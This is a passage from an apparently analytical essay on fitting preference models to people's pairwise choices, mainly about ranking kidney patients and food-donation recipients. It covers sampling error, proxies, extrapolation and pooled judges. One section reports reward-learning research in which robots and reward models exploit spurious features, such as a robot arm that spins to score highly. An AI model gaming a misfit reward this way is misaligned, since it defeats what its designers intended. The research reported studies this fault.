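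The study found that the z-values of the fitted weights on diet and gender averaged about 0 with a standard deviation of about 1, almost exactly what sampling error would produce if nobody cared about either feature. Yet each participant's model still gives diet and gender some weight, and would use it to rank patients. If the z-values for exercise follow a normal curve, more than a quarter of the participants had models that favoured the patient who exercised less. Some of these participants may really have preferred that patient, but sampling error alone would produce many weights with the wrong sign.

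### The same question on different days

These calculations assume that a person's weights stay the same. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by asking people recruited online to compare 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared in every session, and in the larger of the two studies they appeared twice per session. The researchers swapped the patients' sides and shuffled the order of the features so that people would be less likely to recognise the repeats. They analysed everyone who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 participants in the smaller study and 52 in the larger one.

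Three of the six repeated comparisons had an obvious answer, and participants gave their usual answer to these at least 99 per cent of the time. The other three were meant to be controversial, and participants departed from their usual answer to these 12 to 14 per cent of the time in the larger study and 5 to 10 per cent in the smaller one. The paper's abstract gives the rate as about 10 to 18 per cent. Only 5 of the 52 participants in the larger study were perfectly consistent on all six comparisons.

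Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. On the controversial comparisons in the larger study, people took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones (13.7 seconds versus 9.1 on one comparison). They also changed their answers more often when their fitted model gave the two patients similar scores. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern, so these changes aren't evidence against it. But they make the weights harder to estimate, because comparisons between patients with similar scores reveal the most about how a person trades one feature against another, and those comparisons also get the least reliable answers.

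Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models agreed across all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, two logistic regressions fitted to different sessions from the same person agreed on 82.7 per cent of pairs. Models of different people, fitted to all their sessions, agreed only slightly less often, on 77.7 per cent.

Changes of mind do not explain all of this disagreement. In the same test on a simulated judge who consistently followed a fixed list of priorities, the judge's models agreed on only 89.3 per cent of pairs. They disagreed on the other 11 per cent or so because each session contained only about 60 questions, most of them new. Real participants' models disagreed on about 17 per cent of pairs. If the simulated judge is a fair stand-in for real people, more than half of that disagreement would remain even if nobody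 ever changed an answer.

### Facts that people read into a feature

More answers reduce sampling error, but they don't help when people respond to something the analyst hasn't recorded. In the interviews by Keswani and colleagues, eight of the 20 participants used a patient's age as a guide to life expectancy. Five took a long wait as a sign of urgent need, and three thought that weekly working hours could indicate a patient's quality of life after the transplant. One of these three was drawn to working hours during a comparison, "even though I said that shouldn't matter", because they seemed to indicate something about quality of life.

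In such cases the feature is a proxy, and its weight combines what the person values with what they assume. In the running invented example, the weight on waiting is 0.4 points per year. That weight could arise if the judge gives 2 points for each unit of medical urgency and assumes that each year of waiting adds 0.2 units. The model works as long as that assumption holds, but a patient who has waited 10 years and is still fairly well gets 4 points for urgency that doesn't exist. If the hospital later adds a direct measure of urgency and keeps the old weight on waiting, the model counts urgency twice.

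A weight can also take the wrong sign because the analyst left out a feature that people saw. Suppose the invented judge gives 0.4 points per year of waiting and 2 points per child dependent, but the analyst omits dependents from the model. If patients in the sample have on average 0.3 fewer dependents for each extra year of waiting, the fitted weight on waiting is roughly 0.4 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.2, so the model lowers a patient's score for waiting longer.

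Drawing the features at random prevents this flip, because waiting and dependents would then be unrelated, but omitting a feature still reduces accuracy. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) fitted linear models to at most 50 answers from each of a set of simulated judges. The more of a judge's features they hid from the model, the fewer new choices it predicted correctly. Random drawing also can't stop people from reading urgency into a long wait, since they associate the two even when the sample doesn't link them.

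### Causal confusion in reward learning

Robotics researchers have studied similar faults under the name causal confusion, in which a model depends on features that merely accompany what people care about. In preference-based reward learning, a person compares pairs of recorded movements, a program fits a Bradley-Terry model to the choices, and a robot then learns to maximise the fitted score, called the reward.

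Tien and colleagues ran the first systematic study of causal confusion in this setting. They used simulated robots and computer-generated preferences, so they could compare the fitted score with the true one. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target. The true score depended only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the model also received the speed of the joints. Fast movement happened to be slightly more common in the better attempts, and even after being fitted to 52,326 comparisons, the model gave it a small positive weight. A robot trained on the fitted score folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. It succeeded in 10 per cent of trials, compared with 83 per cent for a robot trained on the true score. The fault got worse as the researchers added more irrelevant features.

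Omitting features was just as damaging. In the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time when the model could observe the food, but only 4 per cent of the time when it couldn't. In the second case, the model put too much weight on the position of the spoon, and the robot spilled the spoon's contents while bringing it to the patient's mouth.

A robot can search for movements with extreme values of an irrelevant feature, but a hospital can only choose among the patients on its list. A small spurious weight should therefore do less harm in a kidney ranking than in robotics, unless some patients have extreme values of that feature or can change it to gain priority.

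Language models have the same problem. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a test that asked models to pick the odd one out of five foods. In one version, each training question had four fruits and one other food, so "choose whatever isn't a fruit" was always right. Models trained this way often did no better than guessing on other kinds of food. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives response length as an example of a feature that can raise a model's score without improving the response.

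One remedy is to ask people for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to pick up a box big enough for toys. Every question offers a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always chooses the large red box. A model that uses only colour fits these answers perfectly, but then picks a small red box over a large blue one. If the person adds "because it picks up the large box", the ambiguity disappears. The paper's method uses such statements to steer the fitting towards the stated reason. When features that had varied together in training no longer did so, the method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as those it was compared with. The remedy assumes that people state the reasons they actually act on.

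### One weight for two situations

Sometimes the model includes every relevant feature, but the importance of one depends on another. Suppose an invented judge gives larger organisations 0.4 points per 100 people when the donation is large, because they can distribute the food before it spoils. For small donations, the judge takes away 0.4 points per 100 people. If three quarters of the questions concern large donations, a single weight comes out at roughly 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.2. This is half the right size for large donations and has the wrong sign for small ones. With equal numbers of large and small donations, the weight would be about zero, and size would look irrelevant to a judge who always considers it. (Pooling people with opposite views can produce the same cancellation.)

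Adding donation size to the linear model wouldn't help. Both organisations in a question are candidates for the same donation, so its size cancels out. The analyst has to add a feature such as organisation size multiplied by donation size, or fit separate models for large and small donations.

In their 2024 simulations, Keswani and colleagues included judges for whom the effect of one factor depended on others, and linear models became less accurate as the number of these interactions grew. They cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argued in "The Additive Fallacy" (1988) that the moral weight of one factor can depend on which others are present. If he is right, such a factor has no single correct weight, however carefully the questions are sampled. The fitted weight is an average over the combinations in the questions, so it can be wrong for some of them, especially rare ones, which contribute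 least to the average.

### Spurious weight or unavowed reason?

When a model puts weight on a feature that a person calls irrelevant, the model may be wrong, or the person may be acting on a reason they haven't noticed or wouldn't admit to. Constraints that forbid sign flips can't show which is true, because they only force the model to match what the person says.

The analyst can begin by refitting the model to new answers and checking whether the weight keeps its sign. If the weight is only sampling error, its sign should vary from one set of questions to the next. A feature the person ignores would have only a 0.2 per cent chance of getting the same sign in all of ten separate sessions. But a stable sign rules out only sampling error. Poverty and income would stay correlated in every session if the analyst kept drawing from the same areas, and a single weight would still average over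 large and small donations.

The new questions therefore need to vary the feature separately from the features it is correlated with. In the invented food example, the analyst could ask about pairs of areas with equal poverty but very different incomes. Someone who doesn't care about income should favour the richer area about half the time. In 20 such questions, they would have about a 4 per cent chance of favouring either the richer or the poorer area 15 times or more. The income differences should be large, because a weak preference would barely show if the two areas were almost alike.

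A question in which only one feature differs shows people what the analyst is testing, so a person who is embarrassed to favour slim patients might deliberately alternate between answers. The analyst should therefore also vary that feature at random in questions where several other things differ. If the preference keeps appearing there but vanishes when the two patients differ only in weight, it is more likely that the person has a reason they don't admit.

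A feature may still be a proxy, and researchers can test for this by stating the fact that people might be inferring from it. Keh and colleagues told participants that the patients had no other health problems and similar chances of benefiting from the transplant. Drinking and smoking still lowered a patient's priority, so participants probably weren't using them only to predict medical success. Keh and colleagues suggest that people read such habits as signs of how responsibly patients look after their health. However, the researchers didn't ask participants for their reasons, and some participants may not have believed that the patients' chances were similar.

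People's reports of their own weights are informative but imprecise. In the same study, participants rated the importance of each feature before the comparisons and ranked the features afterwards. The average rank correlation with the fitted z-values was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.36 for the rankings. The researchers take this as a sign of limited self-insight, but the z-values contain so much sampling error that even people with perfect insight would not have matched them closely.

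Correct predictions don't show that a model relies on the person's reasons, because with only two possible answers it can pick the right one for the wrong reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, examined language models that choose the better of two texts and explain why. Even in leading models, about 20 to 30 per cent of the correct choices came with reasons that were flawed when compared with human explanations.

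Once the analyst has found the reason for a fitted weight, the person may change their mind about it. The participant who had ruled out working hours came to see them as a sign of quality of life. Deleting that weight would discard information about quality of life, but keeping it would penalise patients who can't work but live well. A better test would describe quality of life directly and check whether working hours still affect the participant's choices. If someone still favours slimmer patients after similar checks, body weight does influence their choices. They would then have to decide whether a hospital should follow those choices or their stated view that body weight shouldn't count.

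## Why do accuracy tests miss these faults?

Analysts usually check a fitted model by its held-out accuracy. They set aside some of a person's answers, fit the model to the rest, and count how many of the set-aside answers it predicts correctly. *Community priorities for obesity prevention among low-income adults in Kuala Lumpur*, a survey about which health measures people would vote for, sets aside one of its twelve questions. If the model's predictions match the answers to it, the researchers consider the fitted preferences reliable.

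The set-aside questions usually come from the same source as the fitting questions. If a program generated the fitting questions with waits of 0 to 10 years, the test questions will have waits in that range too. The linear model matches the invented judge with the 10-year cap throughout that range, so it will do exactly as well as a model with the correct cap, however many questions the test has.

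In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues describe a held-out test as a guarantee about average performance on future data from the same distribution. They call a fitting procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on such a test. In their experiments with medical images, health records and text, they changed only arbitrary fitting details, such as the random seed. The resulting models had similar held-out accuracy but behaved differently on tests designed to probe them.

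Adding a few long waits to the test questions would barely help. Suppose 2 per cent of them resemble the earlier invented pair in which A has waited 25 years and B has waited 5. The linear model picks A, but the judge with the cap does so only 14 per cent of the time. A model with the cap picks B and is right 86 per cent of the time. That difference of 72 points, on 2 per cent of the questions, lowers the linear model's overall accuracy by 1.4 points, which is less than the 2 points a single answer contributes in a test of 50 questions.

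Small gaps of this kind occur in practice. Cousins and colleagues compared a model that recovered a simulated judge's six-year threshold for waiting with a logistic model that missed it, and found that their accuracy differed by only two points. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026) compares three models of travel choices and concludes that they differ less in accuracy than in what they reveal about how people choose.

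### Twenty-three models for a food charity

In 2019, Lee and colleagues published a study in which people could inspect and reject the models fitted to their answers. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food to organisations serving people in need. Its staff matched each donation to a recipient by hand, and 20 per cent of the organisations were receiving 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would save staff work and spread the food more evenly.

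The study began with 23 participants: three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six from donors, and six volunteer drivers (counting as one a couple who answered together). In a one-hour session, each participant answered 40 to 50 randomly generated questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation.

| Feature | Values in the questions |
| --- | --- |
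| Travel time from the donor | 0 to 60 minutes or more |
| Clients served per month | 0 to 1,000 |
| Access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood | normal, low or extremely low |
| Median household income there | $0 to $100,000 or more |
| Poverty rate there | 0 to 60 per cent |
| Time since the last donation | 1 to 12 weeks, or never |
| Donations in the past three months | 0 to 12 |
| Type of donation | common (such as bread) or uncommon (such as meat) |

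Lee and colleagues based these ranges on real data and left out improbable combinations, such as very high income with very high poverty. This kept the questions realistic, but it also made income and poverty correlated. A test with the same restriction would reveal little about whether a model had divided the weight correctly between the two.

The researchers fitted a linear Thurstone-Mosteller model to each participant's answers, with separate models for common and uncommon donations if the participant cared about the difference. In a second session, each participant wrote a scoring rule that gave points to different values of each feature, tried it on three to five questions, and adjusted it. Thirteen participants later answered another 50 to 100 questions so that the researchers could refit those participants' models.

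To compare the two methods, the researchers asked all remaining participants the same 50 new questions. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers chose these questions, and it reports no test beyond the ranges in the table.

Across the fourteen participants with results for both methods, the fitted models correctly predicted an average of 83 per cent of the new answers and the handwritten rules 78 per cent. The fitted model did better for ten people and worse for three, with one tie. Individual accuracy ranged from 56 to 94 per cent for the fitted models and from 68 to 92 per cent for the rules. These individual figures are also quite uncertain because each person answered only fifty questions. For example, 45 correct predictions are compatible with a true accuracy from about 79 to 96 per cent.

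### Why five people chose their own rule

The researchers then asked participants which model better represented their beliefs. They labelled the models "X" and "Y", showed a graph of the points each assigned across the range of every feature, and went through every test question where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Of the 15 people who completed the study, ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule.

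Four of these five thought their rule was better at weighing what mattered to them and screening out what didn't. Some fitted models contained patterns that people disagreed with, such as a score that kept rising with an organisation's size. Participants could object to such a pattern once they saw it on a graph, however well the model had predicted their answers.

The fifth was the director of a shelter and food pantry. His fitted model predicted 90 per cent of his new answers and his own rule predicted 76 per cent, but he chose the rule. He believed a policy should follow from defined principles, and he didn't trust the answers he gave case by case. Higher accuracy wouldn't have met this objection, because accuracy measures agreement with the answers he doubted. But his choice isn't evidence that the fitted model would have failed outside the sampled ranges.

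The ten choices in favour of the fitted models are also hard to interpret. Many participants had built the fitted model last, so it reflected their current thinking. Some preferred its linearity to their own rules, which often moved in steps. This gives some support for a straight line, at least within the ranges on the graphs. One staff member found that her written rule expressed her ideals about equity, while her fitted model put more weight on practical matters such as travel time. She chose the fitted model because she thought those mattered more in practice.

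### Why the straight line predicted better

The paper's appendix reports that many participants had scores that rose and then fell, and several gave the most points to medium-sized organisations. To fit these shapes, the researchers added the square of each feature to the model. The new model captured the shapes of people's preferences more accurately but was slightly less accurate on held-out answers. The researchers also tried polynomials of up to degree four, which include products of different features, and accuracy fell with every increase in degree. They kept the linear model because it predicted well and was easy to explain.

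For these comparisons, the researchers held out 14 per cent of the answers, only six or seven questions from someone who had answered 40 to 50. The appendix doesn't give the accuracies of the curved models, so it's unclear how much worse they were. Lee and colleagues think the likely cause was the number of weights these models had to estimate from the same answers for the seven features that describe a recipient.

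| Model with seven features | Weights to estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Linear | 7 |
| Linear terms and squares | 14 |
| All terms up to degree 2 | 35 |
| All terms up to degree 3 | 119 |
| All terms up to degree 4 | 329 |

Statisticians divide a model's prediction error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that would remain even with unlimited answers, because the model can't take the right shape. Variance is the error from estimating the weights with too few answers. Adding terms to a model usually reduces the bias and increases the variance.

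Suppose a judge of food donations mildly prefers medium-sized organisations, so that the square of size, standardised like the other features, has a true weight of −0.4. Leaving this term out adds a squared bias of 0.4² = 0.16 to the average squared error in an organisation's score. In the earlier calculation, the standard error of a weight was about 0.25 with 50 answers, so including the term removes the bias but adds a variance of 0.25² ≈ 0.06. Because the added variance is smaller than the bias removed, including this one term improves the predictions.

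But an analyst who doesn't know which preference is curved might add squared terms for all seven features. The added variance is then 7 × 0.0625 = 0.44, nearly three times the squared bias it removes. The curved model therefore predicts worse on average than the linear model, even though only the curved model has the right shape. With 200 answers, the added variance falls to 0.11 and the curved model predicts better. The two models predict equally well at about 137 answers.

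Adding a squared term can lower held-out accuracy because there are too few answers to estimate the curve, so a lower accuracy doesn't show that the person's preference is linear. Lee and colleagues had good reason to keep the linear model for predicting more answers of the same kind, but the missing curve matters much more beyond the sampled range. If the invented questions cover sizes from 0 to 1,000 evenly, leaving out the squared term makes the score 0.9 points too high for an organisation with 1,000 clients and 4.9 points too high for one with 1,500.

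Fitting the squared term to 50 answers doesn't make the larger organisation's score reliable either. At 1,500 clients, the standard error of 0.25 in the weight becomes an error of about 3.1 points in the score. A test on organisations with 0 to 1,000 clients would reveal neither problem.

### Running the models on past donations

Lee and colleagues also ran all 23 participants' models on 1,760 donations that the charity had handled over five months in 2018. For each donation, every model ranked the available organisations, and a voting rule combined the rankings, giving more votes to the charity's staff than to the other groups. The next table compares the results with the staff's actual decisions.

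| Outcome | Charity's staff | Algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 is perfectly equal, 100 is all to one organisation) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the areas served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

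On these measures, the algorithm did what the charity wanted, spreading the food more evenly and sending more to poor areas without longer drives. Choosing recipients at random would have spread the food more evenly still, with a Gini index of 32, but it wouldn't have favoured poor areas.

These results don't show whether the models ranked organisations as the participants would have, because the paper doesn't compare the simulated decisions with participants' own choices for the same donations. In a separate session, participants reviewed lists of recommendations and said how well they thought the lists reflected their own model. This was a useful check on the combined ranking, but it didn't measure how each person's model performed in unfamiliar cases.

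The charity's records also contain values outside the sampled ranges. The organisation that received 59 donations in five months would have received about 35 in three months at a steady pace, but the questions went no higher than 12. This extrapolation may be harmless. If a model lowers an organisation's priority for each recent donation, it will probably rank one with 35 near the bottom, whatever the line's shape above 12.

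Random test questions also rarely compare the leading candidates with each other, which is a problem even for organisations within the sampled ranges. The charity's software listed the top twelve recommendations from a pool of up to 380 organisations. If the researchers had drawn test pairs at random from a pool of 380, only about one pair in 1,100 would have contained two of the top twelve. A model could therefore predict 90 per cent of random comparisons correctly and still rank the leading candidates badly.

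### Tests that leave the sampled cases

An analyst who has already collected the answers can start by holding out questions with extreme values, rather than a random selection. In the invented kidney data, the analyst could fit the model to patients who have waited up to 6 years and test it on those who have waited longer. D'Amour and colleagues call a test on deliberately different data a "shifted evaluation".

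Suppose a judge stops counting waiting time after 6 years. If two patients would gain the same number of life-years, but one has waited 10 years and the other 6, the linear model predicts that the judge will choose the first patient 83 per cent of the time. The judge chooses each patient half the time. Twenty questions like this would usually expose the error. But the same test would miss a cap at 10 years, because none of the held-out waits would be longer than that.

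Holding out combinations tests whether the model can add up features it hasn't seen together. The analyst could fit the model without any patients who have both a long wait and a large gain in life-years, then test it on those patients. It also helps to hold out pairs with large differences in opposite directions, such as the invented patients D, who has waited 10 years longer, and E, who would gain 18 more life-years, because almost any model will predict the answer when one patient is far ahead on everything.

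For cases outside the range of the existing answers, the analyst has to ask new questions. One way to find useful questions is to fit several models, keep those with similar held-out accuracy, and look for candidates they rank differently. In the running example, three questions like the one about the 25-year and 5-year patients would usually settle whether the linear model or the model with the 10-year cap is right. The linear model predicts that the person will choose the patient with the longer wait almost every time, while a person whose judgments follow the cap would have only about a 5 per cent chance of doing so in two or more of the three questions.

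The analyst should ask for a person's own choice before asking whether they accept the model's most extreme implications, because someone who sees the model's answer first may defer to it. If the two differ, the person can reconsider, and the model's answer may change their mind. The food-donation researchers did something similar when they went through the disagreements on the 50 test questions. They could have added questions with an organisation serving 3,000 clients or a drive of two hours.

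An analyst can also expose a fault before an extreme candidate appears by plotting a curve for each feature. The graphs in the food-donation study showed participants how a model treated size, although they covered only the range of the inputs. For the kidney model, the analyst could plot the score for waiting from 0 to 30 years and mark the longest wait that people's answers cover. Anyone who thinks that waiting should stop counting at some point could then say where the curve should level off. Separate curves can't show how features affect one another, so the analyst would still need to test combinations of features.

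*Incorporating Domain Knowledge in Deep Neural Networks for Discrete Choice Models* (2023) uses such curves to examine models of how people choose between trains, cars and other transport. If a train becomes slower, the alternatives should become more attractive. One neural network's predictions followed this pattern until train journeys were 30 per cent longer, after which some of its probabilities moved slightly the wrong way. The paper concludes that the network performs poorly outside the region it was fitted to. The check needed no new answers from travellers, but it relied on knowing which way the curve should go.

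### When a short exam is enough

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for a short set of questions that would show whether a robot's goals match a person's. They prove that such a test exists if the robot acts rationally and its reward function and the person's are linear in the same features.

In the kidney example, a linear model passes a two-question exam if it prefers 10 extra years of waiting to 19 extra life-years, and 19 extra life-years to 9 extra years of waiting. These answers put its exchange rate between 1.9 and 2.1 life-years per year of waiting. More questions of this kind would narrow the interval, and the result would hold for every patient if the person's score were also linear. But the judge with the 10-year cap would give the same two answers, so passing the exam wouldn't reveal that the judge and the model disagree about a 25-year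 wait.

Brown and colleagues point out that the features can be complicated functions of what the robot observes, so linearity rules out less than it seems to. One such feature could be "years waiting, up to 10". But the proof requires the person and the robot to use the same features, and an analyst would already have to know about the cap to include that one.

### Has anyone run such a test?

A brief search found no allocation study that had fitted a model to people's choices, asked them about candidates beyond the sampled ranges, and reported how well the model predicted their answers. Boerstler and colleagues came closest when they compared kidney models from different sessions, including on pairs of patients that nobody had judged. But all the patients were within the ranges of the original questions, and two models that agree on a pair can both be wrong.

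Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, takes a different approach to the problem that real preferences come with "no answer key". He created a simulated population with known moral preferences, generated 104 million answers from it, and fitted a model for prioritising humanitarian aid. The model passed all sixteen checks that he had specified in advance, including recovering the correct order of importance for seven criteria. (Nowak acknowledges that two of the checks are weaker than their titles suggest, and he hasn't yet fitted the model to real answers.)

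The same method could measure the errors caused by extrapolation. A researcher could simulate judges whose preferences have caps, peaks and interactions, fit a model to their answers about ordinary cases, and compare its predictions with their known choices in extreme cases. This would show how large the errors become for each kind of judge, but finding out which kinds are common would require answers from real people.

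## How much does the fitted rule depend on which pairs were asked and whose answers were pooled?

A linear model can exactly match the invented judge with the 10-year cap if the analyst asks only about waits of up to 10 years, but no linear model can if some questions involve longer waits. When longer waits are included, the fitted weight on waiting is a compromise between years the judge counts and years the judge ignores, and it depends on how often the analyst asks about each.

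Suppose all the questions about waiting compare patients with equal life-years to gain. In some, the waits are 10 and 5 years, and the judge chooses the patient with the longer wait 88 per cent of the time. In the rest, the waits are 15 and 10 years, and the judge chooses each patient half the time. Both differences are 5 years, so a linear model must predict the same probability for both questions. The best-fitting probability is the overall share of answers that favour the longer wait. If the two questions are asked equally often, this is 69 per cent, which is too low for the first question and too high for the second.

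The next table shows how the mix of questions changes the model. The weight on life-years stays at 0.2 because other questions, about patients with equal waits, determine it. The last column covers the earlier pair, in which A has waited 25 years and would gain 1 life-year, while B has waited 5 years and would gain 20 life-years.

| Invented example: share of waiting questions that compare 10 years with 5 | Weight per year waiting | Life-years that offset one year | Predicted chance of choosing A |
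| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.40 | 2.0 | 98.5% |
| 75% | 0.26 | 1.3 | 80% |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.8 | 36% |
| 25% | 0.08 | 0.4 | 9% |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| The judge's own choices | (no single weight) | (no single rate) | 14% |

Every row describes the same judge and assumes unlimited answers, so the differences come entirely from the choice of questions.

Pukdee and colleagues prove a general version of this. With unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry fit minimises the average distance between the person's true choice probabilities and the model's predictions, and each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the questions. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true probability p and a prediction q, it is

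p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. If some model in the family being fitted makes it zero for every pair asked, the mix of questions doesn't matter. Otherwise, the mix determines which errors remain in the fitted model. Pairs that nobody compared don't enter the average, so errors on them don't affect the fit.

A model with a curved score could match the judge with the cap, but some people's choices don't follow any score. The invented judge from earlier, who ignored differences in waiting of two years or less, chose F over G, G over H, and H over F. Suppose the judge makes each of these choices 90 per cent of the time, and the model can give each patient any score. If the analyst asks all three questions equally often, the model gives the three patients equal scores. If the analyst asks about H and F less often than the other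 two pairs, the model ranks F first, then G, then H. If F and G are the pair asked about less often, the order is G, H, F.

Analysts can check for this problem before they trust any score. Pukdee and colleagues show that a Bradley-Terry model can represent the choice probabilities only if each candidate can be given a single number such that the odds for every pair are the ratio of the two candidates' numbers. The odds for F over H must then equal the odds for F over G multiplied by the odds for G over H. This judge favours F over G by 9 to 1 and G over H by 9 to 1, so a Bradley-Terry model requires odds of 81 to 1 for F over H, but the judge's actual odds are 1 to 9.

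### Predicting answers and recovering weights

Even when a person's score is linear, their answers may not determine its weights. Suppose a judge always answers consistently and values a year of waiting at exactly 2 life-years. Each question sets one extra year of waiting against either less than 1 extra life-year or more than 5. Any exchange rate between 1 and 5 fits all the answers and will also predict the judge's answers to new questions in the same ranges. But if one patient has waited 10 years longer and another would gain 19 more life-years, the judge picks the first patient, while a model with a rate of 1.5 picks the second.

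Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik distinguish between predicting people's answers and recovering the weights behind them. If people answer without error, a computer can learn to predict their answers to new pairs from the same source. The number of comparisons it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of features and in inverse proportion to the rate of wrong predictions the analyst will accept. For many sources of pairs, though, no reasonable number of randomly drawn comparisons is enough to recover the weights, even if people answer without error.

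Noise makes prediction harder in the worst case. If the source produces only pairs with nearly equal scores, the answers are close to coin tosses, and the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially with the accuracy required. The paper proves this for a broad class of noise models, including Bradley-Terry and Thurstone-Mosteller. It also shows that prediction becomes feasible again if the features are well spread and the noise meets certain conditions.

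Noise in the answers can, however, help analysts estimate the weights. A noisy judge picks the higher-scoring candidate more often when the gap in scores is larger, so the judge's answers also indicate the size of the gap, which error-free answers would not. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik cite an earlier result that analysts can recover linear weights from randomly drawn pairs if the answers follow a Bradley-Terry model and the features vary enough in every direction.

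If analysts can choose the questions, they can recover the weights efficiently with or without noise. For example, an analyst could ask the consistent judge to weigh one year of waiting against 3 life-years. The judge prefers the life-years, so the exchange rate must be below 3. Each further question can halve the remaining interval, and ten questions would narrow it from 4 life-years to about 0.004. But these results all assume a linear score, so ten questions about waits under 10 years wouldn't reveal a cap at 10 years.

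### When the range changes the judgment

In these examples the judge's views stayed fixed while the questions changed. Real people may also give a feature more or less weight depending on the range of values they see.

Psychologists and decision analysts have studied this in multi-attribute utility models, which rate options by adding up weighted features. These models usually rescale each feature so that the worst value in the range is 0 and the best is 1. The weight is then the value of moving from worst to best, so a wider range requires a larger weight. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* found that people adjust their weights too little when the range changes. The bias was smaller when the researchers inferred weights by regression than when people stated ratios of importance directly.

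*Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) described two earlier experiments on the same question. The results suggested that people already have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance, and don't want to revise their weights when the set of options changes. That is a sensible way to answer a question about importance in general, but the analyst then doesn't know which range the weight refers to.

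The size of the bias also depends on the method. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared three methods in two experiments. When people rated importance directly, their weights did not change with the range. When they judged the value of a swing from worst to best, or how much of one attribute would make up for another, their weights changed with the range, but less than the theory requires. People also gave the most important attribute more weight in the trade-off judgments than with the other two methods. Published estimates of the adjustment run from below 0.1 to almost 0.8, where 0 is no adjustment and 1 is full adjustment.

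For example, suppose a person answering questions for a kidney model sees waits of 0 to 10 years and values the whole range at 4 points, or 0.4 per year. If the questions had covered 0 to 20 years, the person would value the whole range at 8 points after adjusting fully, but at only 6 points, or 0.3 per year, after adjusting halfway. A model fitted to the narrower range would give a 20-year wait 8 points, which is 2 more than the person would give it after adjusting halfway. At 0.2 points per life-year, that difference offsets 10 life-years.

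Weights fitted on a narrow range and applied to a wider one will therefore tend to be larger than the person's answers about the wider range would imply. The evidence for kidney comparisons is indirect, because these studies mostly asked people for weights or trade-offs. Choosing between two patients is more like making a trade-off than rating importance, so I expect people to adjust to the range somewhat, but probably not fully.

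A range effect can look like saturation, since both make long waits count for less per year. An analyst could separate them by randomly assigning people to questionnaires with waits of up to 10 or up to 20 years and including some identical questions in both. If the two groups answer the identical questions differently, the range has changed their judgments. If they answer them alike but the 20-year group gives little weight to years beyond 10, the effect is saturation.

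### One score for people who disagree

The fitted rule also depends on whose answers are pooled. The food-donation project fitted a separate model to each participant and held a vote among the models. Many researchers instead fit one model to everybody's answers, which treats disagreement between people as noise in one person's judgments.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that when this model's inputs leave out what makes judges differ, it ranks candidates by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average chance of winning against the others. This holds if the model can give each candidate any score and the analyst draws the pairs uniformly at random.

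Suppose 60 of 100 judges rank three patients S, T, U, and the other 40 rank them T, U, S. S wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others. T wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with S and all of its comparisons with U, for an average of 70 per cent. A model fitted to the pooled judgments therefore puts T first, although a majority prefers S to either of the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that Bradley-Terry fitting inherits from Borda count.

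The result also depends on which pairs people are asked to compare. If the analyst never asks about T against U, the model puts S first. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled pairs unevenly in a simulation of a robot pushing a cube, and the best-fitting order differed from the Borda count order in 107 of 153 conditions (*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*).

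Borda count also gives too little weight to strong preferences, because a comparison records which option the judge chose but not how much the judge cared. In an example from *Distributional Preference Learning*, low-income students were a minority who cared a lot about receiving information on Pell Grants, and the pooled model underweighted their preference.

### A model that contradicts everyone

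A Borda ranking at least respects unanimous views, but a linear model can't produce every ranking. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, asked whether pooled linear models meet two basic conditions:

- Pareto optimality: if every judge prefers one candidate to another, the model ranks that candidate higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some set of weights can produce it, the model gives that ranking.

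They prove that a broad class of fitting methods can violate both. These methods choose the weights that minimize the total penalty across all answers. The theorem covers penalties that are convex and never fall as the rejected candidate's score rises relative to the chosen one's, including the Bradley-Terry penalty, ln(1 + e^(rejected score − chosen score)). The violations can occur even if every judge has a linear score and supplies a complete ranking, so collecting more answers wouldn't prevent them.

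In a hypothetical example, 100 judges each compare every pair of four patients. Eighty judges care only about waiting time, and the other 20 care only about life-years. The analyst fits one linear Bradley-Terry model to all their answers.

| Invented patient | Years waiting | Life-years gained | Score in the pooled model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K | 0 | 19 | −2.07 |
| L | 0.5 | 20 | −2.19 |
| M | 1 | 13 | −1.44 |
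| N | 10 | 1 | −0.39 |

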